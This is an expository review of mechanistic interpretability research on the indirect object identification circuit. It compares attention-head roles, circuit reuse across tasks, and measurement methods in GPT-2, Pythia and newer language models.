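| Negative mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 83–92% | 19.1 | 79% |

Both models detect the repeated name first, then inhibit attention to it, then copy the other name. This order partly follows from the method, since a head can only receive information from earlier layers. The relative depths match less well, so they are a poor guide to which heads correspond. In GPT-2 medium, the movers start in the layer right after the last inhibition head and occupy at least six layers, compared with two in GPT-2 small. Head 7.3 in GPT-2 small and head 14.14 in GPT-2 medium are both at 58% depth, but the first is an S-inhibition head and the second is a mover.

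The three rounds cover five of the seven classes of heads in the original circuit. Finding previous-token heads would have taken another round, into the induction heads' keys, and finding backup movers would have required ablating the main movers. Merullo and colleagues write that all the original components are active in GPT-2 medium, but they present no results for these two classes.

The size of the circuit also depends on the chosen cutoff. When comparing tasks, Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads from each round, the strictest cutoff that still included the heads they had identified. Their counts imply an IOI circuit of 29 heads, or about 8% of the model's heads. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small are 18% of that model's total, but the two studies selected heads by different rules, so this difference doesn't show that the larger model uses a smaller share of its heads for the task.

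### A negative mover that helps

Head 19.1 attends from END to S2 and lowers the subject's logit. Suppose that without this head, Matthew's logit would be 15 and Robert's 12. If the head lowers Robert's logit by 1, the difference between the two grows from 3 to 4. A head like 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which mainly lowers the right name's logit, would instead lower Matthew's logit by 1 and shrink the difference from 3 to 2.

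Patching head 19.1 lowered the logit difference more than patching any other head in the first round. This head, which has the largest direct effect in GPT-2 medium, works by lowering the wrong name's score rather than by copying the right name. "Direct" here means that the effect passes through no other attention head. The patch still changes the output of later MLPs, which may account for some of the effect.

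The two models also control their negative heads' attention differently. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers control where the negative heads attend in IOI, so the negative heads suppress the name that the name movers copy. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues patched into the queries of negative head 19.1 and found that heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9 mattered most. These are mostly different from the heads that influence the ordinary movers.

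It is not clear how these three heads direct head 19.1 to the subject. Heads 16.0 and 18.2 have no obvious attention pattern. Head 18.9 tends to attend to the possible answers in the color task, which doesn't explain what it does with names.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 medium controls the two kinds of mover through separate subspaces (sets of directions) of the residual stream. A head's queries are sensitive to some directions and not others, so one signal could steer the ordinary movers toward Matthew while another steers head 19.1 toward Robert. They think this separation may result from scale, since the ordinary and negative movers in GPT-2 small both attend to the indirect object. They present this as a guess that needs further work.

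There is reason to doubt that scale explains the difference. GPT-2 small already has a head that behaves somewhat like 19.1. Wang and colleagues' backup name mover 9.7 also attends to S2 and lowers the subject's score. Its effect is weak, but its existence suggests that this behavior may be stronger in GPT-2 medium rather than unique to it.

GPT-2 medium also has negative heads of the older kind, which work against the right answer. McDougall and colleagues had tested head 10.7 in GPT-2 small by comparing a query that represents a predicted token with keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the predicted token itself, as expected of a head that attends to words the model is about to copy. When they ran this test on every head in GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out most were among the three with the most negative effect on IOI. Head 19.1 therefore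 exists alongside the older negative heads. McDougall and colleagues did not work out the full mechanism of these heads in GPT-2 medium.

Two models are also too few to separate the effect of size from chance differences in training. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-2 small and five other models with the same architecture, which differed from each other only in their random seeds. In each model, they took the 14 most influential heads for IOI and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differed in which name was repeated. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs at END with those from the other prompt and checked whether the model switched to the other prompt's answer. The smallest subset that switched the answer more than 90% of the time had two or three heads, depending on the model.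 Models of the same size can thus differ in how many heads carry the answer, so a difference between one small and one medium model may not be due to scale.

Inhibition head 12.3 also departs from the original circuit. Like the other two inhibition heads, it affects the movers' queries, but unlike them it also lowers the logits of the names it attends to. When it attends to the subject, it can therefore help both by steering the movers away from Robert and by lowering Robert's logit directly. This fits the paper's measurements of how far the residual stream favors the right answer before and after each attention layer. For IOI, the attention layers containing 12.3 and 19.1 both produce clear jumps toward the right answer. The roles of inhibition heads and negative movers therefore overlap somewhat in GPT-2 medium.

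### How far the replication goes

The replication is good evidence that GPT-2 medium has heads similar to those in GPT-2 small, connected in a similar way. Merullo and colleagues followed the original procedure closely, but this did not guarantee the same result. The procedure fixes only which heads' inputs to investigate next. In each round the researchers still compared all the earlier heads, so the second round could have revealed a different mechanism for influencing the mover heads. When they used the same procedure on the color task, that round did reveal a different kind of head.

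GPT-2 medium is a limited test of whether transformers in general learn this circuit, because it comes from the same developer as GPT-2 small and shares its basic design, tokenizer and training data. The test sentences also have the same form, with the two names joined by "and". Agreement between the models shows that the circuit isn't unique to one set of weights, but it could still depend on features that the GPT-2 family shares.

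The replication also does not establish that the two models pass the same information between their heads. In GPT-2 small, the position signal matters more than the token signal. The example pair in the GPT-2 medium study changes both at once, because making Matthew the giver instead of Robert changes both the repeated name and the place of its first mention. A drop in the logit difference after such a patch therefore cannot show which signal the inhibition heads carry. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) later included GPT-2 medium in a comparison of subspaces at S2 and END instead of individual heads.

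For IOI, Merullo and colleagues measured only how patching into the movers' queries changed the answer. They didn't check whether patching also shifted the movers' attention toward the subject, as it does in GPT-2 small, although they did check for a shift in attention on the color task.

The role of the MLPs also remains open. Merullo and colleagues let them recompute normally in every run and never patched their outputs in the IOI search. Because that search compared only attention heads, it could not support their claim that MLPs play almost no part in IOI. In GPT-2 small, removing only the first MLP makes the model prefer the wrong name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP layers, and that ablating one task's circuit damages another task about as much as ablating its own. If this also holds for GPT-2 medium, the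 MLPs may be necessary for IOI without doing anything specific to it. A list of attention heads could then describe how the model selects a name but omit much of what it needs to produce one.

The largest gap is that Merullo and colleagues did not report faithfulness for the whole circuit. They also did not report completeness or minimality. Path patching shows that certain heads matter, but not how much of the task they can do together, so GPT-2 medium has no faithfulness figure to compare with the 87% for GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium also has more mover heads, spread over more layers, so a list of its most important heads could easily omit others that do the same work.

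## Do the same heads serve other tasks?

Most of the heads that GPT-2 medium uses for IOI also help it name the color of an object in a list. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports a 78% overlap between the two circuits. If mover heads copy names, colors and other words alike, they could be useful to almost any language model, and we would learn little about IOI in particular from finding them in Pythia or Llama.

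### Naming the color of an object

The Colored Objects task is a simplified version of one in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt begins with a solved example, which is a question about three colored objects and its answer. The rest of the prompt is a list of three more objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and a question about the color of one of them. If the question is about the pencil, the correct continuation is "Blue". Merullo and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts from 17 kinds of objects and 8 colors. For path patching, they paired each prompt with one about a different object in the list.

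GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colors but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time (guessing would give 33%), so the circuit being traced often fails.

They worked backwards in three rounds, as they had for IOI. Patching into the output again revealed mover heads, most of them the same as in IOI. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 contributed the most, 28% and 13% of the logit difference. The movers attend from the colon at the end of the prompt to the color words, and raise the logits of the words they attend to.

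In the second round, into the movers' queries, the researchers found what they call content gatherers instead of the inhibition heads seen in IOI. These are heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, and a weaker fourth, 13.3. They attend from END to the question, mainly to the second mention of "pencil" and to the word "color". They steer the movers toward the right color, whereas the inhibition heads in IOI steer the movers away from the wrong name.

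To test this role, Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Blocking attention to the object's name alone also reduced accuracy to chance, but blocking attention to "color" did not reduce it. The solved example already shows that the answer should be a color, so the model may not need that word.

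In the third round, patching into the content gatherers' values identified duplicate-token and induction heads such as 6.4 and 9.3. They attend from the second "pencil" to the first, or to the token after it, as they do with repeated names. The study does not explain how a pointer to "pencil" then makes the movers attend to "blue", the word before it.

The IOI inhibition heads are active on this task but don't help. They attend to all three colors, and to the answer of the solved example, without favoring the wrong colors. Patching them improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. Negative mover 19.1, the most important head for IOI, attends mostly to the first token and contributes about 1% of the logit difference.

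### How much overlap is 78%?

Merullo and colleagues counted 32 heads in the IOI circuit, the color circuit or both. Of these, 25 (78%) belong to both. Four belong only to the IOI circuit (the three inhibition heads and 19.1) and three only to the color circuit (the content gatherers), so the circuits have 29 and 28 heads. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads (29 × 28 / 384). This baseline is a little low because the search tends to find heads in certain layers, but even if both circuits were drawn from the same 128 heads, they would share only about six by chance.

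The researchers chose Colored Objects because they had noticed that, like IOI, it requires the model to select one of several options in the text. The 78% is therefore not an estimate for a typical pair of tasks. The researchers also examined two tasks that resemble IOI less.

In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Induction heads attend from the final "17" to "32", and MLPs in later layers do most of the comparison. In the world capitals task, the model completes "The capital of France is". Early MLPs add information about the country at the position of "France". Mover heads then attend to that position and raise the logit of "Paris". These heads can therefore pass on information that earlier layers have stored at a word's position, as well as copy the word itself.

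| Task | Heads in circuit | Shared with IOI | Expected by chance | MLPs in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Objects | 28 | 25 | 2.1 | Not searched |
| Greater-than | 9 | 3 | 0.7 | 9 |
| World capitals | 7 | 4 | 0.5 | 9 |

Merullo and colleagues report that the IOI circuit contains 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit (17%) and 4 of the 16 in the capitals circuit (25%). These percentages understate how similar the tasks are. At least half the components in the greater-than and capitals circuits are MLPs, which could not match because the IOI search never tested MLPs. Among attention heads alone, IOI shares 3 of 9 with greater-than and 4 of 7 with capitals. The greater-than count would be 4 of 9 if it included head 14.14, which the researchers elsewhere treat as an IOI mover.

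Colored Objects still stands out because 25 of its 28 heads also serve IOI. The heads that IOI shares with the other tasks have general functions. Those shared with greater-than are induction heads (6.15, 7.2 and 9.9), and those shared with capitals are movers (16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12). The overlap with Colored Objects also varies by model. In the same study, five of the ten most important heads were common to both tasks in GPT-2 Large, but none were in GPT-2 XL.

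A count of shared components can't show whether one task's circuit would work for another. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested this by running circuits on tasks other than their own. The circuit for naming the country that a given capital belongs to and the circuit for naming the category a word belongs to had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. Merullo and colleagues did not run this test on IOI and Colored Objects. The IOI circuit would probably do poorly on Colored Objects, since it lacks the content gatherer heads that give the mover heads information about which object the question refers to.

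### Repairing the color circuit

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model would make fewer mistakes if the inhibition heads kept the movers away from the wrong colors, as they do with the wrong name in IOI. They overrode the attention of inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 and negative mover 19.1, making each head place half its attention at END on one wrong color and half on the other. If the question was about the blue pencil, the heads attended to "black" and "yellow".

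| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The full intervention corrected 441 of the model's 504 errors and introduced no new ones. Some of the remaining errors come from particular heads. Head 19.15, for example, copies "brown" too often, sometimes even from the solved example.

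The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence of reuse than it seems, because the researchers gave the model the answer. GPT-2 medium already limits its choice to the three listed colors, so marking two of them as wrong identifies the third. The result for head 19.1 can be explained without a circuit, because this head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to and the researchers forced it to attend to the two wrong colors. Inhibition head 12.3 also has some of this direct effect on the logits.

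The change in the movers is better evidence. When the researchers forced the inhibition heads' attention, the movers' attention to the wrong colors fell by an average of 8.7%, and their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%. The movers' direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Heads that were more important for the answer before the intervention tended to gain more from it (rank correlation 0.69). Inhibition heads affect movers the same way in IOI, so the connection between them works for colors as well as names.

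The experiment therefore shows that the inhibition heads can steer the movers on a second task, but not that they normally do so. Without the intervention, they slightly hurt performance. The study also has no control that makes other heads from the same layers attend to the wrong colors, so it is hard to say how special these three heads are.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model can't use its inhibition heads here because the necessary information arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the signal about which object the question concerns may still be incomplete when the inhibition heads run. A deeper model could have similar heads in later layers, where the signal would be ready. The researchers did not test this explanation.

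### Inhibition heads at work in lists

Better evidence that models use inhibition heads for other tasks comes from GPT-2 small, which uses them on ordinary web text without any intervention. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the heads mostly active in lists and other places where the text should not repeat itself. In a comma-separated list, for example, the heads attend from a comma to the items already mentioned.

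The researchers also worked out the form of the signal that these heads send to mover 9.9. In GPT-2 small, the OV matrix, which determines what a head writes, is a sum of 64 simple parts:

OV = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each part reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to another, with a strength s. To see which parts the mover responds to, the researchers used the composition score ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖), where W₁ is one part of the inhibition head, W₂ is the matrix that determines the mover's attention, and the double bars denote a matrix's overall size. The score is high if W₂ is sensitive to the direction W₁ writes to.

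Only one or two parts of each inhibition head scored highly. The top-scoring part of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Deleting a single head's top-scoring part usually reduced the mover's preference for the indirect object over the subject by 7 to 14%, but deleting head 7.3's had little effect.

These parts encode a position rather than a name. When the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along a single direction and varied its strength, mover head 9.9 switched its attention between the first name and the second, regardless of which name was the subject. A signal to avoid the first item could apply to any pair of items, so it would be useful in lists as well as in IOI.

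Makelov and colleagues had warned that patching a direction can activate a dormant pathway, so the researchers also measured how the answer changed when they swapped the signals along the inhibition heads' directions between pairs of IOI sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference and made the model choose the other sentence's answer 35% of the time. The directions therefore strongly affect the output, though other parts of the model often still keep the correct name's logit higher.

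To test longer lists, the researchers devised the Laundry List task. Each prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as expected. One direction could move the mover's attention only to the first or last object, but a combination of three directions could also select objects in between. The researchers raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86% by setting the values along these directions to match the right answer's place in the list. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's level with four. In the space these directions span, the regions for different objects became small and broken up at around nine or ten objects, which may be why the model has trouble with long lists.

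The gain in accuracy has the same limitation as the repair of the color circuit, because the researchers used the right answer to choose the setting. They also designed the task to activate the inhibition heads. But the heads attended to repeated objects, and were active on web text, without such help.

### When the IOI prompt itself changes

Reuse within IOI is also complicated. Wang and colleagues summarized the circuit as an algorithm that finds all the names, removes any that are repeated and outputs the one that is left. This algorithm should fail on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, which repeat both names. The indirect object's name appears twice in DoubleIO and three times in TripleIO, so removing all repeated names leaves nothing to output.

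GPT-2 small still tends to answer correctly. When "Mary was happy" is inserted before "John gave a drink to" in the usual sentence about Mary and John, the model returns "Mary" with about 89% confidence. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that a similar insertion caused more errors, but far fewer than the stated algorithm implies.

A 2026 test repeated a name without referring to the person again. In matched sentences, John and Mary went to either "Mary Park" or "Cedar Park" before John gave something away. Across 128 pairs, the extra "Mary" lowered the average logit difference by only 0.23 and reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%.

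The attention patterns suggest why the effect was so small. The duplicate-token heads detected the repetition, placing an average weight of 0.53 to 0.57 on the first "Mary", compared with almost none in the control sentences. But the S-inhibition heads still attended mainly to the second "John", and the name movers to the indirect object. Marking a name as repeated is apparently not enough to suppress it, because the S-inhibition heads also have to read that mark. Something other than repetition seems to direct them to the subject of the last clause, but the test did not use patching and so could not identify it.

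The descriptions of the heads' roles are thus more reliable than the algorithm that summarizes them. If another model answers DoubleIO prompts correctly, that is not evidence against a GPT-2-like circuit, because GPT-2 small also answers them correctly.

### Do unrelated tasks share circuits in newer models?

Two tasks could share components because they use the same algorithm, or because the model needs those components for almost everything. Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), argue that earlier work on reuse, including the study behind the 78% figure, did not separate these explanations. To separate them, they compared IOI with addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about colors, and two sets of school science questions. They used five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. All five scored 100% on IOI.

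Li and Subramani scored every attention head and MLP for each of 1,000 sentences per task, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of patching a component without patching it. The method multiplies the difference between the component's outputs on the original and altered prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that output. The gradient is averaged over several points between the two prompts. They kept the top 10% of components for each sentence, and the task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the sentences.

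The table shows the average composition of the circuits for single IOI sentences. The overlap column compares the IOI task's circuit with those of the other five tasks. Overlap is the share of components in either circuit that belong to both, calculated from the average set sizes that Li and Subramani report.

| Model | Heads in IOI circuit | MLPs in IOI circuit | Overlap with other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
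| Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 of 208 | 22.2 of 26 | 80% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 2.0 of 208 | 22.0 of 26 | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.2 of 672 | 21.8 of 28 | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 48.4 of 672 | 21.6 of 28 | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | 88.7 of 1,152 | 30.3 of 36 | 38% |

In both Gemma models, the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic are identical, but this is not good evidence that the model evaluates "true and false" by the same steps it uses to find an indirect object. The circuits also showed little task specificity under ablation. Across all tasks and models, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

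These results are stronger evidence about MLPs than about attention heads. The IOI circuit of Gemma 2 2B contains most of the model's MLPs and almost none of its heads, so we should expect removing it to damage other tasks too. Ablating this circuit did barely more harm than ablating a random control set. But Li and Subramani meant the control to have as many MLPs as the circuit, and only about five MLPs outside the circuit were available.

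The results also depend heavily on the method. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which uses different rules to compute the gradients. Attention heads then made up 81% of Gemma 2 2B's IOI circuit instead of 5%, and the circuit's overlap with other tasks' circuits fell to about 25%. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, less than the 56% average for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. With relevance patching, a task's own circuit was also somewhat more important to it than other circuits were, by 5.4 points.

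The 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects is not just a result of shared MLPs, because that count included only attention heads. Greater-than also shares a much smaller part of its heads with IOI. It is still untested whether the 25 shared heads matter for unrelated tasks. Merullo and colleagues did not, for example, ablate them and measure the damage to greater-than.

In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that all six tasks share, of which 14 are MLPs and three are attention heads. Head 4.10 places 76% of its attention at END on the beginning-of-text marker, which often means a head is doing little. Head 9.21 divides its attention between that marker and the rest of the prompt.

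The third, 15.18, is more relevant to IOI. It places 47% of its attention on the names in IOI sentences, 34% on the digits in addition problems, and 47% on the words "true" and "false" in Boolean logic. It seems to attend to whatever items a task is about, so someone who looked only at IOI could easily mistake it for a name mover. The analysis used 16 prompts per task and did not test what the head writes.

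Smaller units didn't isolate the IOI mechanism either. For most tasks, circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific than those made of whole components, but ablating the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 sparse autoencoder features that recurred across IOI sentences left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each sentence's own most important features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

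### The same head can do different work

Even if two tasks depend on the same head, the head may do something different in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares heads across tasks and across prompting styles for the same task. On average, 73% of the "lexical task heads" for a task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples, and these shared heads produced the same outputs. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. But a head that served several tasks often produced different outputs for each.

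Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, changed a head's role without changing the prompt. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B three numbered facts about which of three points have arrows between them, and asked whether the arrow in Fact 1 was present. They then added a fixed vector to the residual stream in an early layer. This vector was the average difference between the model's activations on questions about Fact 2 and on questions about Fact 1.

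Both models now answered as if the question were about Fact 2. Counting edits in both directions, they switched their answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. Random vectors never changed the answer.

The researchers measured how much of the variation in two attention heads' output depended on each fact in each model. After the edit, the share that depended on Fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma's two heads, and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen's. The heads now responded to a different fact, although the weights and the written question had not changed.

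These are not IOI heads, and the study doesn't test name movers. But it shows why researchers can't count a head found on another task as a name mover until they test it on IOI sentences. A single head may also matter little in models of this size. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored one of the two heads to its original output and left the edit in place, they recovered at most 1.6% of the change in the answer's logit margin.

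## Do the components recur across the Pythia sizes?

The components recur, with some differences, at the Pythia sizes that researchers have traced in detail. Tigges and colleagues found name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, connected in the same order as in GPT-2 small. However, the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads, and some of Pythia's copy suppression heads lower the logit of the wrong name instead of the right one. They labeled heads by lenient criteria, so the evidence for each role is weaker than it is for GPT-2 small.

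Pythia suits this question because its models differ mainly in size, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters according to *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025). EleutherAI trained all of them on the same text in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens. For each model, it released 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Pythia is a harder test of the GPT-2 small circuit than GPT-2 medium, because it has a different developer and different training data. McDougall and colleagues mention two technical differences as well. EleutherAI trained Pythia without dropout, and Pythia uses separate matrices to embed tokens and to compute logits, while GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both.

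### Two methods with different results

Tigges and colleagues used two methods to look for circuits. The first finds a set of connections that can do the task, but not what each connection does. The second assigns roles to heads but doesn't measure how well those heads do the task together.

They found the sets of connections in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that Li and Subramani applied to whole components. They used 70 IOI sentences and paired each with a corrupted version that repeats the other name, so that "John gave a drink to" becomes "Mary gave a drink to". EAP-IG estimates how much the logit difference would change if a connection carried its value from the corrupted sentence. For example, if the sending component's output rises by 2 along some direction, and each unit lowers the logit difference by 0.3, that direction contributes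 −0.6. EAP-IG adds up these products over all directions.

This method takes the same number of runs however many edges a model has, so the researchers could repeat it at every checkpoint. They ranked the edges by the absolute size of their scores and searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other edges carried corrupted values. If the full model's logit difference is 4.0, for example, the circuit's must be at least 3.2. The circuit could contain at most 5% of the model's edges, which would be about 1,600 in GPT-2 small.

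A small part of each model is therefore enough for the task, but a circuit can pass this test without containing any name movers. The Pythia-70M circuits are also hard to interpret because that model does not learn IOI.

To identify roles, Tigges and colleagues used path patching on models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They worked backwards from the output, as in the GPT-2 studies, and classified the heads they found in each round:

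- Among heads that directly affect the logits, a name mover needs a copy score above 10%, and a copy suppression head needs a copy-suppression score above 10%.
- Among heads that affect the name movers, an S-inhibition head has to pass the three-part test of the position signal.
- Among heads that affect the S-inhibition heads, an induction or duplicate-token head needs an above-average score for that kind of attention. The researchers also inspected these heads by hand.

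Pythia 6.9B and 12B were tested on the task but not searched for circuits, because the search would have taken too much compute.

### The circuit in Pythia-160M

Pythia-160M has 12 layers and 144 heads (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025), the same as GPT-2 small, so we can compare the two models layer by layer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the 14 heads of the Pythia circuit by role. It uses this circuit and five others to test whether an AI agent can work out what heads do.

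| Role | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.6 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Duplicate-token | None | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Induction | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Lowers the right name | 9.1, 9.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Lowers the subject's name | 8.9 | 9.7 (a weak backup head) |

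The induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads all start one layer earlier in Pythia than in GPT-2 small. The head numbers don't correspond. Head 10.7, for example, is a name mover in Pythia-160M but a negative name mover in GPT-2 small.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the Pythia circuit works like this:

1. At "went", the token after the first "John", head 2.6 attends to "John" and leaves a trace of the name.
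2. At the second "John", the induction heads find this trace and attend to "went". Their output marks John as repeated and contains the position of the first mention.
3. At END, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass this information to the name movers' queries.
4. The name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.
5. Head 8.9 lowers the logit of "John", which helps, while heads 9.1 and 9.5 lower the logit of "Mary".

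GPT-2 small detects the repeated name in two ways, through duplicate-token heads and through induction heads. Pythia-160M seems to use only induction heads, but the larger Pythia models also have duplicate-token heads.

This absence may be partly due to how Tigges and colleagues tested for duplicate-token heads. Their test used random tokens, so it would miss a head that seems to react only to repeated names, such as 0.10 in GPT-2 small.

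If induction is the only route, it matters more whether its heads do what their labels imply. Haklay and colleagues question the label of head 2.6, the only head in the circuit labelled a previous-token head. Their agent did not consistently find it attending to the previous token, so they checked it on 150 passages from the Pile, a large text collection. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may still attend to the previous token at "went" in an IOI sentence, but it is not a previous-token head in general.

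*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) presents a stronger challenge, reporting no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M. Venkatesh gave the model 200 random sequences in which token A is followed by B and A later reappears as the last token, so the model should predict B. Its loss was 7.7 higher than that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, and removing up to 20 heads did no further harm.

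This result probably reflects the test more than the model. A model without induction heads should do about as well as guessing, but Pythia-160M did far worse, so it must have confidently predicted something else. He and colleagues found heads that carry the answer on an induction task in ten training runs of this model, though each run required at least twelve such heads. The ability to do induction seems to exist in Pythia-160M but to depend on many heads.

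Haklay and colleagues also tested the role labels without relying on anyone's description of the heads. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For every pair of heads in the circuit, they separately swapped the weights that control attention and the weights that control what a head writes. They defined the distance between two heads as the average change in the output probabilities over 40 sentences. They then computed a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high if heads are closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups.

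The published groups scored 0.10 in Pythia-160M and 0.21 in GPT-2 small, while random groups scored −0.24 and −0.28. The Pythia labels therefore capture some real structure, but less clearly than the GPT-2 small labels do. Four of the Pythia groups contain only one head, which the usual formula scores as zero, and this may explain part of the gap. The agent's best grouping for Pythia scored 0.15, so the published grouping isn't the only reasonable one.

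### Copy suppression that helps

Copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small's performance on IOI, but Tigges and colleagues report that such heads help in Pythia. They suggest that both names already have high scores when these heads run, and that the heads then lower the score of the name that appears more often, John.

In Pythia-160M, head 8.9 works as described, but head 9.5 lowers the score of "Mary", as does the negative name mover 9.1. The model thus has both helpful and harmful negative heads, as GPT-2 medium does.

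*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* suggested that scale might explain why GPT-2 medium has a helpful negative head, 19.1. Pythia-160M makes this less likely, because it has no more heads than GPT-2 small but still has a helpful negative head among the main members of its circuit. Differences in training or architecture could be responsible instead, as could chance variation between training runs. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia too, but it was weaker than in GPT-2.

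Tigges and colleagues also report that the S-inhibition heads' signal guides the attention of Pythia's name movers but not of its copy suppression heads. This again resembles GPT-2 medium, where the heads that guide head 19.1 mostly differ from those that guide the ordinary movers.

A separate analysis of Pythia-160M partly contradicts this. In an appendix to *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues used path patching on the same task and found that inhibition head 6.6 influences head 9.5. They call 9.5 a mover head, but Haklay and colleagues list it as a copy suppression head that hurts performance. The two labels would be easy to confuse if 9.5 attends to the indirect object, because both kinds of head can attend to the same name and differ only in whether they raise or lower its score. Merullo and colleagues show that the heads are connected but give no copy score for 9.5. If the copy suppression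 label is right, at least one copy suppression head does receive the S-inhibition signal.

The two analyses agree that 6.6 is an inhibition head and that 4.11 is an induction head that feeds it. Merullo and colleagues also found that 6.6 communicates with 9.5 mainly through one of the simple parts that make up its OV matrix, as the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do with their mover. The value along this part separates sentences in which the indirect object comes first from those in which the subject does, so the inhibition signal seems to encode position in Pythia-160M too.

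### How much of each step the known heads explain

The ratio described earlier, for the step into the name movers, is one of three that Tigges and colleagues used to compare models of different sizes. There is one for each round of path patching:

- **Output:** the effects of name movers, negative name movers and copy suppression heads on the logit difference, divided by the effects of all heads.
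- **Name movers:** the effects that S-inhibition heads have through the name movers, divided by the effects that all heads have through them.
- **S-inhibition heads:** the effects that induction and duplicate-token heads have through the S-inhibition heads, divided by the effects that all heads have through them.

The output ratio counts every effect by its absolute size. Suppose three name movers contribute 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5 to the logit difference, a copy suppression head contributes 0.4 by lowering "John", and the effects of all other heads add up to 0.8. The known heads account for 2.6 of the total 3.4, so the output ratio is 76%.

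In the Pythia models tested this way, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, heads of the expected types generally accounted for more than 50% of the measured effect at each step, and for more than 70% at the output step. These ratios stayed fairly stable over training once the circuit had formed. For the two earlier steps, however, a ratio just above 50% leaves almost half of the effect to heads of unknown function.

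Two models could also have the same ratio even if copy suppression helps one and hurts the other. If the copy suppression head in the example lowered "Mary" instead, its contribution would be −0.4. The ratio would still be 76%, but the known heads would together add only 1.8 to the logit difference instead of 2.6. The study's treatment of harmful heads is also unclear. According to the main text, the analysis included a head only if ablating it lowered the logit difference. That would exclude 9.1 and 9.5, but both are in the published circuit.

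The total used for the 76% ratio covers only attention heads, not MLPs, and the study does not test the 14 heads of the Pythia-160M circuit for faithfulness. The ratio therefore does not mean that the known heads could produce 76% of the logit difference on their own. The 80% threshold applies to the EAP-IG circuits, which are different sets of components.

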